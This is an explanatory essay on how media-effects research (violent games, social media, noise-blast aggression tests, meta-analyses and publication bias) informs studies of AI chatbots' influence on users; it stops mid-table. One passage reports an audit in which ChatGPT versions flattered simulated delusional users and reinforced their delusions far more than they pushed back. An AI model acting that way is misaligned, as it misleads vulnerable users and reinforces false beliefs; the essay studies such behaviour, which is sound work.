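# What research on violent games and social media teaches studies of AI influence on users

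## How studies measure what a medium does to its users

Media-effects research, a branch of psychology and communication science, studies how media such as television and video games affect the people who use them. Researchers have looked for effects on aggression, fear, sleep, mood and political opinion. They now apply much the same methods to AI chatbots.

Concern about how media affect their users is old. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, traces nearly identical questions through comic books, television, video games and social media. She argues that researchers start afresh each time because they lack a theory that carries over from one medium to the next, so firm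 answers come too late to guide policy. A recurring worry can still be right. Scholars also disagree about what their predecessors believed. Jensen and Neuman (2024), in *The Effects of Elihu Katz*, point to historical research that undercuts the textbook account of alternating phases of "strong" and "weak" media effects.

Current claims about AI's influence on users fall into three groups: persuasion, dependence and belief change. Persuasion means a system shifts someone's opinions or choices in a direction somebody intended. Dependence means users come to need the system in a way that harms them. Belief change means a shift in what users think is true, intended or not, such as giving up a conspiracy theory or developing a delusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence, found that AI systems were at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in many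 laboratory studies, but it found little evidence from ordinary life. As evidence on dependence, it cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. It found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. The evidence on minors is even more limited, according to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a Virginia state document.

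### From a question to a measure

Suppose a team of psychologists wants to know whether talking to a chatbot every day makes people dependent on it. Dependence is a construct, which means researchers can't observe it directly and must infer it from something they can record. So the team writes six statements, such as "I would feel uneasy without the chatbot", and has people rate each from 1 to 7.

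Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. Unease at being without a chatbot is a doubtful measure of emotional dependence, because a translator who uses the chatbot for work would feel uneasy without it, just as they would without a good dictionary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception in its definition of emotional dependence, and the translator may have none of these. Researchers could instead count minutes of use, which would be a proxy outcome, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. Research on violent games similarly used the loudness of a noise blast as a proxy for aggression.

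If a questionnaire measures dependence poorly, the study's results are unreliable whether scores rise or stay flat. Rising scores may reflect convenience rather than dependence, and flat scores may hide an increase in dependence that the questionnaire could not detect. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* makes this second point about negative findings in general.

Readers often cannot check how well a study measured what it meant to measure. Goos, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting*, examined 77 measures from well-known psychology experiments that laboratories around the world had repeated. The original articles gave all the information needed to evaluate and reuse a measure in only 5.2% of cases. About a third of the measures with several items had a reported figure for reliability, meaning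 the consistency of the answers. Reliability is also easier to achieve than validity, meaning that a measure captures what it is supposed to. Six statements about convenience, used to measure dependence, would produce very consistent answers and still miss dependence.

### Sample and design

The team must now find participants. If it advertises on a forum for chatbot enthusiasts, its findings may not apply to other users. Paid survey panels can also bias the sample, because people who spend hours on online questionnaires may be unusually comfortable with software.

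The cheapest design is the cross-sectional study, in which researchers survey many people once and check whether heavy users score higher on the outcome being studied. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) describes a survey in which more frequent chatbot users reported more emotional attachment to chatbots. Use may create attachment, attached people may use chatbots more, or a third factor such as loneliness may drive both. The reverse path is plausible because some studies suggest that existing vulnerabilities drive heavier AI use. Measurements of use are also less accurate when people report it from memory. Device or service logs avoid that problem, but a record of minutes does not show what people used the time for.

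In a longitudinal study, researchers survey the same people repeatedly. They can then compare each person with that same person a month earlier, which rules out stable differences such as personality as an explanation, and see which change came first. If use rises in March and dependence rises in April, it is less likely that dependence caused the rise in use. Another event, such as a divorce in February, could still have caused both.

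Only a randomised design accounts for outside events, such as a divorce, that could affect both how much people use a chatbot and the outcome being measured. Researchers might recruit 100 adults and randomly assign each to talk to a chatbot for twenty minutes a day or write in a diary instead. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so a later gap larger than chance would produce suggests that the assignment caused it. For a service that people already use, researchers can run a deactivation experiment, in which randomly chosen users give up the service for a time.

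Random assignment makes groups comparable on average at the start of a study, but it doesn't prevent bias that arises later. People who have talked to a chatbot for a month and are then asked whether they miss it can guess the hypothesis. If the guess changes their answers, that change is called a demand effect. Differential attrition, which is unequal dropout between groups, can also create a false difference. If bored participants quit the chatbot group but stay in a comparison group that keeps a diary, the remaining chatbot users will look more attached than the full group was.

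A subtler problem is forced exposure, which means giving participants a message or conversation they might never have chosen. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested its effects in two experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants first said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. They rated AI support as superior only if they had chosen the AI. An ordinary randomised trial would have averaged the participants who chose the AI with those who didn't, and its result would have described neither group well. But forced exposure does not distort every outcome, since talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time whether or not they had wanted it at first.

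The same experiments show that exclusions can act like dropout. Shi and colleagues kept 529 of the 596 people assigned to the AI, or 89%. They assigned 1,069 people to human conversations, about half of them as listeners, and kept 415 of those who shared an experience, or roughly 78%. One exclusion rule, set in advance, removed conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages, and a human partner can stop replying, which a chatbot does not do. If the rule mostly removed poor human conversations, it made the human partners look better than they were.

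### The size of the result

After four weeks, the chatbot group in the imaginary trial averages 3 points more on the dependence questionnaire, which is scored from 6 to 42. Whether 3 points is a large difference depends on how much people's scores vary. An effect size states how large a difference or association is on a common scale. For two groups, researchers usually divide the difference between their averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of the typical spread of scores, and call the result d. With an SD of 7 points, d is 3/7, or about 0.43.

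A value of d = 0.2 means that the group averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlap almost completely. A random person from the group with the higher average would outscore a random person from the other group 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Surveys usually yield a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear association. *Meaningful Associations Redux* gives the conversion from d for two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), and *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* gives the reverse, d = 2r / √(1 − r²). For small effects, d is about twice r. Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean, and r² is the share of variance that the two variables have in common. If r = 0.06 between hours of use and well-being, they share 0.06² = 0.0036, or about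 0.4%, of their variance. Predicting each person's well-being from their hours of use, instead of guessing the average for everyone, would then reduce the squared error by about 0.4%.

| d | r | Share of variance | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.4% | 53% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 6% | 64% |
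| 0.80 | 0.37 | 14% | 71% |

Converting a correlation from a one-off survey to Cohen's d changes its unit but does not make it an experimental effect.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling d = 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* stresses that these labels are arbitrary, since a reliable reduction in suicide rates would matter greatly even at d = 0.1. Typical effect sizes also differ between fields. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* reports one estimate that puts small, medium and large effects in social psychology at 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, a small effect that recurs often may add up to more than a rare large one. A small effect may also fade as people get used to the medium, which can only be detected by following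 them over time.

Persuasion studies often report percentage points instead, for example a 9-point shift in agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. That shift is d = 0.3 if answers have an SD of 30 points and d = 0.45 if the SD is 20. Without the SD, a reader cannot compare the shift with anything in the table.

### From the data to the headline

The d of 0.43 came from one of many possible analyses. Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in collecting, scoring and analysing data that can change a result. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 of them. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* counts at least 15 in just the analysis of a typical psychology experiment, including how to treat outliers, missing answers and background variables. If each of 15 choices had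 only two options, there would be 32,768 ways to analyse the same data.

Choosing which measure to report after seeing the results makes false positives more likely. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and the team tests four unrelated measures of dependence. The chance that all four come out non-significant is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 18.5%. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* works through a similar case. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that combining four questionable practices of this kind produced false positives about 60% of the time, a figure that *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) recounts.

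One remedy is preregistration, a dated public record of hypotheses and analysis plans made before the researchers see the data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) particularly emphasize preregistration in *False-Positive Citations*. Another remedy, used after the data are collected, is a specification curve, also called a multiverse analysis. It shows the results of all the defensible analyses of one dataset, so that readers can see whether the published result is typical.

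Publication bias is the distortion that arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. In the imaginary trial, with 50 people in each group, an estimate reaches significance only if d is about 0.4 or more. If the true effect is 0.2, about one such trial in six will reach significance, and each of those will put the effect at about double its true size or more. A meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies, recovers the true 0.2 if it includes all six trials but badly overstates it if the five nonsignificant ones were never published. In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before anyone knows the results, which removes the reason to leave nonsignificant results unpublished.

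By the time a newspaper prints "Chatbots make users dependent", a 3-point difference in unease among 100 volunteers has become a fact about everyone.

### What is different about a chatbot

Two people who play the same violent game in a laboratory see roughly the same material. Social media users see different material because an algorithm selects what appears in each person's feed, and a chatbot goes further by writing its replies for each user. Boukes, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape*, describe a shift from broadcasting to conversation that challenges theories built for large audiences receiving one message. When chatbots remember earlier exchanges, the differences between users' experiences grow over time. Fabes and colleagues point out that a user at interaction 500 is talking to a different chatbot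 from the one at interaction 10, partly because the user has shaped it. Two participants in the same "AI condition" may therefore have received quite different treatments by the end of a long trial, and researchers need the transcripts to know what each participant received.

Companies change their chatbots, sometimes without notice. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a second AI play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas and scored how ChatGPT responded. They compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with another project's results from August, both obtained through the programming interface that researchers commonly use. In August, behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed those such as pushing back by roughly ten to one. In October the ratio had reversed. A real change in ChatGPT-5 is a likelier explanation than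 a difference in the two projects' set-up, because the older ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months. ChatGPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much of the harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the chat window that ordinary users see. Anyone trying to repeat a published finding about "ChatGPT" therefore needs to know the version, the date and the route of access.

Researchers can isolate a single feature more easily in a chatbot than in a game. Two games that differ in violence often also differ in speed and difficulty. The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared two chatbots with identical standing instructions, except that one was encouraged to help participants feel confident in the way they were already leaning. Each participant completed ten tasks in random order, some with each chatbot and some with none. A chatbot can also run a personalised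 procedure with thousands of people, though *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that researchers must then check that it follows the protocol.

Researchers also use AI to score the outcome. In the ChatGPT audit, two research assistants and GPT-5 each graded the conversations. The research assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. Kirgis and colleagues found that their main results held whichever grader they used. This makes those results more credible, but matching human graders who agree so little with each other is a low standard for an AI grader. Its scores also need to be checked for construct validity, just as a questionnaire's do.

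## The noise-blast test as a measure of aggression

Psychologists can't let volunteers hit each other, so laboratory experiments on violent games use a milder substitute for violence, usually a blast of noise. In the Competitive Reaction Time Task, people choose how loud a noise their opponent will hear, and researchers treat the choice as a measure of aggression. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) describes the task as the most common measure of aggressive behaviour in laboratory research. Studies of alcohol, prescription drugs and violent Bible passages have also used it.

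Critics question the task's construct validity, because noise blasts may not measure aggression at all. They also object that researchers can score the blasts in so many ways that the same data can support different conclusions. Agreeing on a single scoring method would not make the task a more valid measure of aggression.

### How the test works

The psychologist Stuart Taylor published the original version of the test in 1967. Participants believed they were racing another person to react to a signal. The loser of each round received an electric shock. Taylor measured aggression by the strength of the shock participants chose for their opponent. Later researchers replaced the shocks with noise through headphones, which is easier to use and raises fewer ethical problems.

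Anderson and Dill (2000) describe their version of the test in *Video Games and Aggressive Thoughts, Feelings, and Behavior in the Laboratory*. The participant sits alone in a cubicle and hears instructions over an intercom. If the second cubicle is empty, the experimenter still goes in and reads the instructions aloud so that the participant believes there is an opponent.

Before each of 25 rounds, the participant sets a volume from 0 to 10 and holds down the mouse button to set how long the noise lasts. Level 1 is 55 decibels and level 10 is 100. A yellow box then warns that a tone is coming, and the participant clicks as fast as possible when it sounds. The loser of the round hears the noise the winner chose.

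The computer sets the results and the opponent's noises in advance. The participant wins 13 rounds and loses 12, and the opponent's noises range from level 2 to level 9 and last between 0.5 and 1.75 seconds. After every round, the screen shows the level the opponent supposedly chose. By the end, the computer has recorded 25 volumes and 25 durations for each participant, and the researchers must decide how to turn those 50 numbers into a measure of aggression.

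### What Anderson and Dill found

Anderson and Dill assigned 210 students to play either Wolfenstein 3D, in which the player shoots Nazi guards, or Myst, a slow, nonviolent adventure game. A pilot study had found no significant differences between the two games in heart rate, blood pressure, difficulty or enjoyment, although players rated Wolfenstein more exciting. Each student played for 15 minutes three times, twice in one session and once about a week later, and then did the noise task. The analysis covered 196 of the students.

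The researchers calculated four scores for each participant: the average volume and average duration of the blasts sent after winning a round, and the same two averages after losing one. The game made no significant difference to three of the scores, but after losing a round, the Wolfenstein players sent longer blasts than the Myst players (d = 0.31). Anderson and Dill analysed the logarithm of the duration in milliseconds, and the averages of 6.81 for Wolfenstein and 6.65 for Myst convert to roughly 0.91 and 0.77 seconds. Their conclusion that a violent game increased aggressive behaviour in the laboratory is based on this difference of about 0.13 seconds in how long people held down a button.

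The p-value was about 0.03, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A common correction for four tests divides that threshold by four, to 0.0125, and by that standard the result isn't significant. Anderson and Dill had reasons to expect an effect on this score. Losing a round should provoke retaliation, and their instructions had stressed the duration control because people in earlier work often failed to understand it. But they didn't preregister the experiment, as almost nobody did in 2000, so readers can't tell how firmly they had settled on this score before seeing the data.

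### Does a loud blast mean aggression?

Psychologists commonly define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid it. McCarthy and Elson (2018) explain in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms* that this definition includes a punch that misses but excludes a dentist hurting a patient while pulling a tooth. A noise blast can therefore count as aggression if the person sending it means it to hurt. Other critics object that participants can tell the noise is harmless. McCarthy and Elson reply that harm is a matter of degree and that a mildly unpleasant noise is still harmful to some degree. They add that the least harm that would clearly count as aggression is probably about the most that a laboratory may allow.

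Intent is harder to establish, because people have reasons to choose a loud noise other than wanting to hurt the opponent. A competitive player may hope to slow the opponent down. Another may send one very loud blast to warn the opponent to stop. Outside the laboratory that person could complain, joke or walk away, but in the test they can only send noise, and the programmed opponent will not respond to it. The experimenter has also told everyone to set noise levels, so sending a blast breaks no rule. A participant who guesses what the study is about may also do what they think the experimenter expects, which is a demand effect.

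In one of their own experiments, Elson and colleagues asked 214 students about their motives after the task. Students who said they wanted to hurt their opponent also tended to say they wanted to impair the opponent's performance in order to win, so the questionnaire could not separate aggression from competitiveness.

Retaliation also mattered. In the same experiment, the noise from the opponent in one round explained on average 39% of the variation in the volume a person chose for the next. Some of this may not be retaliation, because the opponent's noises grew louder over the session and participants may have turned theirs up over time anyway. In another experiment, in which the computer varied the opponent's noise at random, the outcome of the previous round and the opponent's settings explained only 13%, about what three irrelevant predictors would explain by chance over 24 rounds. Retaliation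 can still be aggression, but it is very different from unprovoked aggression.

Some evidence supports the test. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which provocation and alcohol each led people to send stronger blasts, and in which scores correlated with other laboratory measures of aggression but not with competitiveness as a personality trait. Defenders also point out that people with a record of aggression choose louder noises. Elson and colleagues recount two earlier critics' reply that the same factor can influence two behaviours without making them the same kind of behaviour. In their example, hot weather makes people drink more water outside the laboratory and rate strangers more harshly inside it, but drinking water is not a form of harsh judgement.

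In Anderson and Dill's study, women sent longer blasts than men, after both wins and losses. The researchers suggested that women may have been less familiar with video games or less happy to play them, or that duration, as an ambiguous sign of aggression, suited the way women express it. If either of the first two explanations is right, the blasts partly measured annoyance at having to take part.

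The evidence suggests that the task measures some willingness to be unpleasant to a stranger who has been unpleasant first. None of it shows that a game that leads players to give longer noise blasts would also make them more likely to commit an assault.

### Thirteen scores for the same data

The scoring has varied widely across articles co-authored by Craig Anderson. They used four separate scores in 2000, then volume multiplied by the logarithm of duration, then volume multiplied by the square root of duration, and later the number of rounds in which a person chose a volume of 8 or higher. Other teams used only the first round, reasoning that the opponent had not yet provoked the participant. Elson and colleagues found that authors often gave no reason for their choice of score.

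To see how much the choice of score mattered, the researchers applied 13 scores, most of the published ones that fitted, to three of their own experiments. In the first, students completed a quest in the role-playing game Oblivion by violence or by stealth. In the second, they played the shooting game Unreal Tournament 3 with either a grenade launcher and gory deaths or a toy gun that fired tennis balls. In the third, they played the football game FIFA against a skilled accomplice who deliberately won or lost. Participants in the third experiment could set only the duration of the noise, so only six of the scores could be calculated.

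| Game | Participants | Comparison | Scores tested | Significant at the 5% level | Range of p-values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oblivion | 214 | Violence or stealth | 13 | 0 | 0.070 to 0.934 |
| Unreal Tournament 3 | 84 | Gory or toy weapons | 13 | 2 | below 0.001 to 0.959 |
| FIFA | 76 | Losing or winning | 6 | 1 | 0.043 to 0.212 |

The strangest results came from the Unreal Tournament data, in which players of the gory version chose volumes of 8 to 10 more often (equivalent to d of about 0.85, a large effect by Cohen's labels). But Elson and colleagues found that the same players also chose quiet blasts, from 1 to 3, more often (d of about 0.68). These differences cancelled out in the average volume, which did not differ significantly between the groups. Depending on the measure, a team could have used this one experiment to report that violent games increase aggression,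 reduce it or leave it unchanged.

Repeated testing does not explain the result for loud blasts. Its p-value was below 0.001, and the threshold after correcting for 13 tests is 0.0038. But the result is hard to interpret, because people moved towards both ends of a scale that is supposed to run from less aggressive to more.

Researchers have kept adding ways to score the test. Lobbestael and colleagues report that a later count by Elson found 157 scoring methods in 130 publications. Most of the methods appeared only once. Pooled estimates for violent games depend on which score each team chose to publish.

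### How often chance would produce a finding

If there is no real effect, testing four independent measures at the 5% level gives an 18.5% chance of at least one false positive. With 13 independent scores, the chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.95¹³).

All 13 scores come from the same few dozen settings, so the real chance of at least one false positive is lower than the 49% expected if the scores were unrelated. In the Oblivion data, a person's average volume and average duration correlated at 0.82. If the violent-game group happens to include a few people who like loud noises, they probably like long ones too, and both scores will be off in the same direction. False positives therefore tend to occur together in the same experiments, and fewer experiments have any. The chance of at least one is 9.75% with two unrelated scores, about 7.7% with two that correlate at 0.82, and 5% with two that always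 agree. With all 13, it is between 5% and 49%, depending on how closely the scores are related.

A team that chooses one score before seeing the data keeps its risk at 5%, even if it chooses an odd one.

### The defence

Warburton and Bushman (2019) argue in *The competitive reaction time task* that flexible scoring is useful because it lets researchers test many different hypotheses. A study of unprovoked aggression, for instance, needs the rounds before the opponent's first blast, while a study of revenge needs the later ones. They accept that researchers must use the task with integrity and that preregistration can raise confidence in the findings, but they see little evidence of misuse. Bushman helped develop the noise version, so he knows it well but also has a stake in it. Elson and colleagues likewise believed that most researchers changed the scoring in good faith. Still, the lack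 of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because if a team tried six scores and published one, the article would look the same as if the team had tried only that one.

Hyatt, Chester and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms*, offer better support. They reanalysed four samples, totalling 600 people, to check how much the links between personality traits and aggression depended on the scoring method. The links varied only modestly, and they were most stable for traits with a well-known connection to laboratory aggression, such as psychopathy. The study examined only personality, so it does not show that the effects of games are equally stable.

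Their results conflict less with those of Elson and colleagues than they first appear to. In the FIFA experiment, the one significant score had an effect size of 0.20 on a scale similar to r, and the other five ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. These estimates are fairly close, but they fell on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold because the sample was small and all of them were near it. In the Oblivion experiment, which had the most participants, the estimates ranged from 0 to 0.10. The choice of score causes the most trouble when researchers look for a small effect in a small sample and report only whether it was significant. Hyatt later warned in *A Morally Driven Case for Increasing Methodological Rigor in Aggression Science* that this choice can meaningfully change a study's conclusions, and urged colleagues to preregister their analyses and share their data and code.

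### The repair

Lobbestael and colleagues tried to use data to determine how the task should be scored. They built a free online version with 30 rounds, in which the opponent sends no noise until round 7. They combined data from 423 people who had done the 30-round task and ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of measurements that rise and fall together. Each person had chosen 60 settings, a volume and a duration for each round. The settings from rounds 1 to 7, which people chose before the opponent's first blast, formed one group, and those from round 8 onward formed another. Volume and duration did not form separate groups. The team therefore recommends two scores, a plain average of all settings before the provocation and another of all settings after it.

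This gives researchers a sensible default, but the data did not require it. Models with more groups fitted the data better, and the team chose two groups because it could not interpret the models with more. The 25-round version of the task, which Anderson and Dill and many others used, produced a single group, so the advice for that version is to average all the settings. Elson and colleagues had recommended a different standard version and advised treating volume and duration as separate measures. The commercial software also varies. Millisecond's *Competitive Reaction Time Task* comes in one version with both settings, one with duration only and one with intensity only.

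Researchers do more to limit false positives by committing to a score before they see the data than by choosing a particular score. This also applies to the automated scores in studies of AI persuasion.

The repair clearly improves validity in one way, because participants learn explicitly that they may set both controls to zero and so refuse to send any noise. But the new scores correlated only weakly with self-reported aggression (0.11 to 0.26, or 1% to 7% of the variance). Many participants had also reached the maximum settings by about round 20, which left no room for an effect to show. And the instructions told people that a blast could affect the opponent's performance in the next round, so a player who only wanted to win had a good reason to choose the loudest noise. Neither score distinguishes that player from an angry one.

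## The dispute over pooled studies of violent games

A single experiment with a couple of hundred students can't settle whether violent games make people aggressive, so both sides have relied on meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Pooling cancels out much of the error when studies err in random directions, but when most of them err in the same direction, it produces a wrong answer with a small margin of error. Psychologists have argued since 2010 about how far this happened in research on violent games.

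### The 2010 meta-analysis and its critics

*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010) pooled 136 papers covering about 130,000 participants. Craig Anderson, who had earlier run the Wolfenstein experiment, wrote it with seven colleagues. They applied stricter quality criteria than earlier meta-analyses. In the studies they rated highest, violent games correlated with aggressive behaviour at r = 0.21 in experiments (equivalent to d = 0.43) and about 0.26 in cross-sectional surveys. They reported little evidence of publication bias and concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression. The psychologist Rowell Huesmann titled a commentary on the paper "Nailing the coffin shut on doubts that violent video games stimulate aggression".

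In a comment called *Much Ado About Nothing*, Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn pointed to earlier meta-analyses that had focused on outcomes closer to serious aggression and had found little effect. They also thought that the unpublished studies in Anderson's collection were a biased sample and that unstandardised aggression measures had inflated the estimates. They objected, too, that Anderson's paper emphasised raw correlations. Boys play violent games more than girls do and get into more fights, so part of any raw correlation reflects sex rather than gaming. Ferguson and Kilburn argued that even an estimate of r = 0.15 would be weak.

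Brad Bushman, Hannah Rothstein and Anderson dismissed these objections as "a school of red herring". They replied that a statistically small effect matters if it accumulates over time, if much of the population is exposed or if the consequences are severe, and that violent games meet all three conditions.

Anderson's team had checked for publication bias with a method called trim-and-fill. The argument then turned largely to whether that method works.

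### What selective publication does to an average

In the imaginary chatbot trial, with a true effect of d = 0.2 and 50 people per group, about one attempt in six would reach significance. Suppose 120 teams run experiments on violent games with the same true effect and group size. The 20 or so significant estimates would average about d = 0.5, and the other 100 about 0.14.

If journals publish only the 20 significant results, a meta-analyst will find an effect two and a half times the true size, even if every team analysed its data honestly. The 95% confidence interval, a range meant to capture the uncertainty from chance, will run from about 0.41 to 0.59 and so exclude the true effect.

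The exaggeration is smaller in larger studies. With the same true effect and publication rule, the average published effect would be about 0.8 in trials with 20 people per group, about 0.28 in those with 200 and about 0.21 in those with 500. Many methods for detecting or correcting publication bias use this pattern.

### How the corrections work

A funnel plot is a graph of each study's effect size against its precision. Small studies scatter widely at the bottom and large ones cluster near the top, so the plot of an unbiased literature looks like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, the plot has a gap in one lower corner. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by fitting a line through the effects and their standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in each estimate) and testing whether the line slopes more than chance would explain.

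A slope can appear even if no one withheld results. Small studies might find larger effects because a more intensive procedure is practical with fewer participants. Results can also be missing when the line is flat, especially if there are few studies or they are all about the same size. In the example with 120 teams, every trial has 50 people per group, so Egger's test can't detect a slope even though five-sixths of the trials are missing.

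Trim-and-fill is meant to correct an asymmetrical funnel plot. It removes the most extreme studies on the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical, takes the centre of what remains, then restores those studies and adds an invented mirror image of each. The method assumes that the missing studies had the most extreme low results. Journals that select for significance also reject modest positive results, and in that case trim-and-fill usually corrects too little. It can also add studies when none are missing, if the asymmetry has another cause.

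PET-PEESE combines two methods. PET, the precision-effect test, extends Egger's line to a standard error of zero, that of an imaginary study too large for chance to affect its result. PEESE does the same with the squared standard error, which gives a curve that flattens out among large studies. Suppose a meta-analysis includes equal numbers of published trials with 20, 50, 200 and 500 people per group, all selected for positive significant results. If the true effect is 0.2, PEESE estimates about 0.20 but PET only about 0.07. If the true effect is zero, PET estimates about zero but PEESE about 0.13. Researchers usually choose between them by testing whether PET's estimate differs significantly from zero, but with a couple of dozen small studies that test can easily lead them to the wrong one.

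Selection models account for how a study's result affects its chance of being published. A simple version estimates the average effect, how much the true effect varies between studies, and how much less likely nonsignificant results are to be published. If journals print nonsignificant results a fifth as often as significant ones, each published nonsignificant result stands for five. This can work even when all the studies are the same size. But estimating the publication rate requires some nonsignificant results; without them, the analyst must assume a rate. The model also assumes that researchers hide whole studies. If a team instead tries several noise-blast scores and reports the best one, it changes the study's result, and the model's estimates may be wrong.

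A related method, p-curve, uses only the significant results. A real effect produces many p-values well below 0.01. If there is no effect, the significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. P-curve estimates the effect size that best fits the observed pattern, but it becomes unreliable when true effects differ a lot between studies.

The guide to the software package *Robust Bayesian Meta-Analysis* notes that there is no consensus on whether PET, PEESE or a selection model is the right adjustment, and recommends averaging over them, weighting each by how well it fits the data. Averaging is reasonable, but it can't help much if all the methods do badly. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) recounts how Amanda Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses with preregistered, multi-laboratory replications on 15 psychology topics. On average, the meta-analyses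 gave effects almost three times as large as the replications. Correcting the meta-analyses with trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE or a selection model did not bring their results meaningfully closer to the replications. A corrected estimate is therefore a rough indication of how large the bias might be, and it can't replace new studies whose results are published whatever they show.

### The experiments lose most of their effect

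Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder applied several of these methods to Anderson's data in *Overstated evidence for short-term effects of violent games on affect and behavior* (2017). Among the experiments on aggressive behaviour, those with larger samples found smaller effects, and suspiciously many p-values fell just below 0.05. The p-curve was roughly flat, as it would be if there were no effect, though it can also look flat when researchers adjust their analyses to reach significance.

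Anderson's team had reported that experiments with better methods found larger effects, which would be strong evidence for a real effect. But Hilgard and colleagues found that restricting the data to the best-rated experiments discarded nearly all the nonsignificant results. The larger effects might therefore reflect stronger selection for significant results rather than better methods.

Trim-and-fill lowered the estimate from experiments only from r = 0.21 to 0.18, but p-curve lowered it to 0.08. Hilgard and colleagues concluded that the effect was at most 0.15 and possibly as small as 0.02. With a one-sided test, an experiment needs about 140 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, and about 960 for an effect of 0.08. Four out of five of the best-rated experiments had fewer than 140 participants.

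Publication bias seemed to have little influence on the cross-sectional correlations from surveys, and Hilgard and colleagues did not dispute that people who play violent games tend to report more aggression. But that correlation could arise because aggressive teenagers like violent games, and tests for publication bias cannot rule that out.

Kepes, Bushman and Anderson, in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern* (2017), accepted that selective publishing had harmed knowledge of violent-game effects but disputed how much. They removed outliers, repeated trim-and-fill with a different statistical model, averaged the five most precise studies and tried a selection model with publication rates fixed in advance. Many results stayed close to the unadjusted figure, so they judged that the true effects were probably only modestly smaller.

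This defence relies heavily on methods that tend to correct too little for publication bias, such as trim-and-fill. Even the most precise studies can be biased when most studies in a literature are small. On the other side, methods such as PET can correct too much. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022), a survey of over 68,000 meta-analyses, estimates that selective publication inflates psychology meta-analyses by d = 0.13 on average. Hilgard's upper estimate for violent games, r = 0.15, implies almost exactly that much inflation, and the p-curve estimate, r = 0.08, implies about twice as much, so neither is implausible.

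New experiments avoid the argument about corrections. In *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* (2019), Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues randomly assigned 275 male undergraduates to versions of one shooting game, modified to vary in violence and difficulty. An accomplice then provoked the students and gave them a chance to retaliate. The violence of the game did not predict aggressive behaviour. With 275 people, the experiment had about a 94% chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.21, but only about a 26% chance of detecting one of 0.08. The result is therefore strong evidence against the original estimate, but it can't distinguish a very small effect from none.

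### Following the same children over time

Years of playing violent games may change a child even if fifteen minutes of play has no lasting effect. To test this, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull (2018) pooled 24 longitudinal studies with over 17,000 participants. Each study measured violent gaming and then, between three months and four years later, physical aggression. After adjusting for the children's initial aggression, the researchers found a standardised association of 0.106. It fell to 0.078 when they included every other available control. They found no evidence of publication bias. Ferguson told Scientific American that an effect this small was essentially meaningless and might be a product of flaws in the studies.

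Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) published a competing analysis, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*. They said that Prescott's team had missed several studies and had sometimes used larger effects than the original articles reported. Their preregistered analysis covered 28 samples and about 21,000 young people, and found r = 0.059 (confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084). Trim-and-fill found no missing studies, and PET-PEESE gave an estimate of 0.060.

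| Studies | Pooled estimate (r or similar) | Adjustment for other differences | Effect of correcting for publication bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments, Anderson's best-rated | 0.21 | Random assignment | Falls to between 0.02 and 0.15 (Hilgard) or modestly (Kepes and colleagues) |
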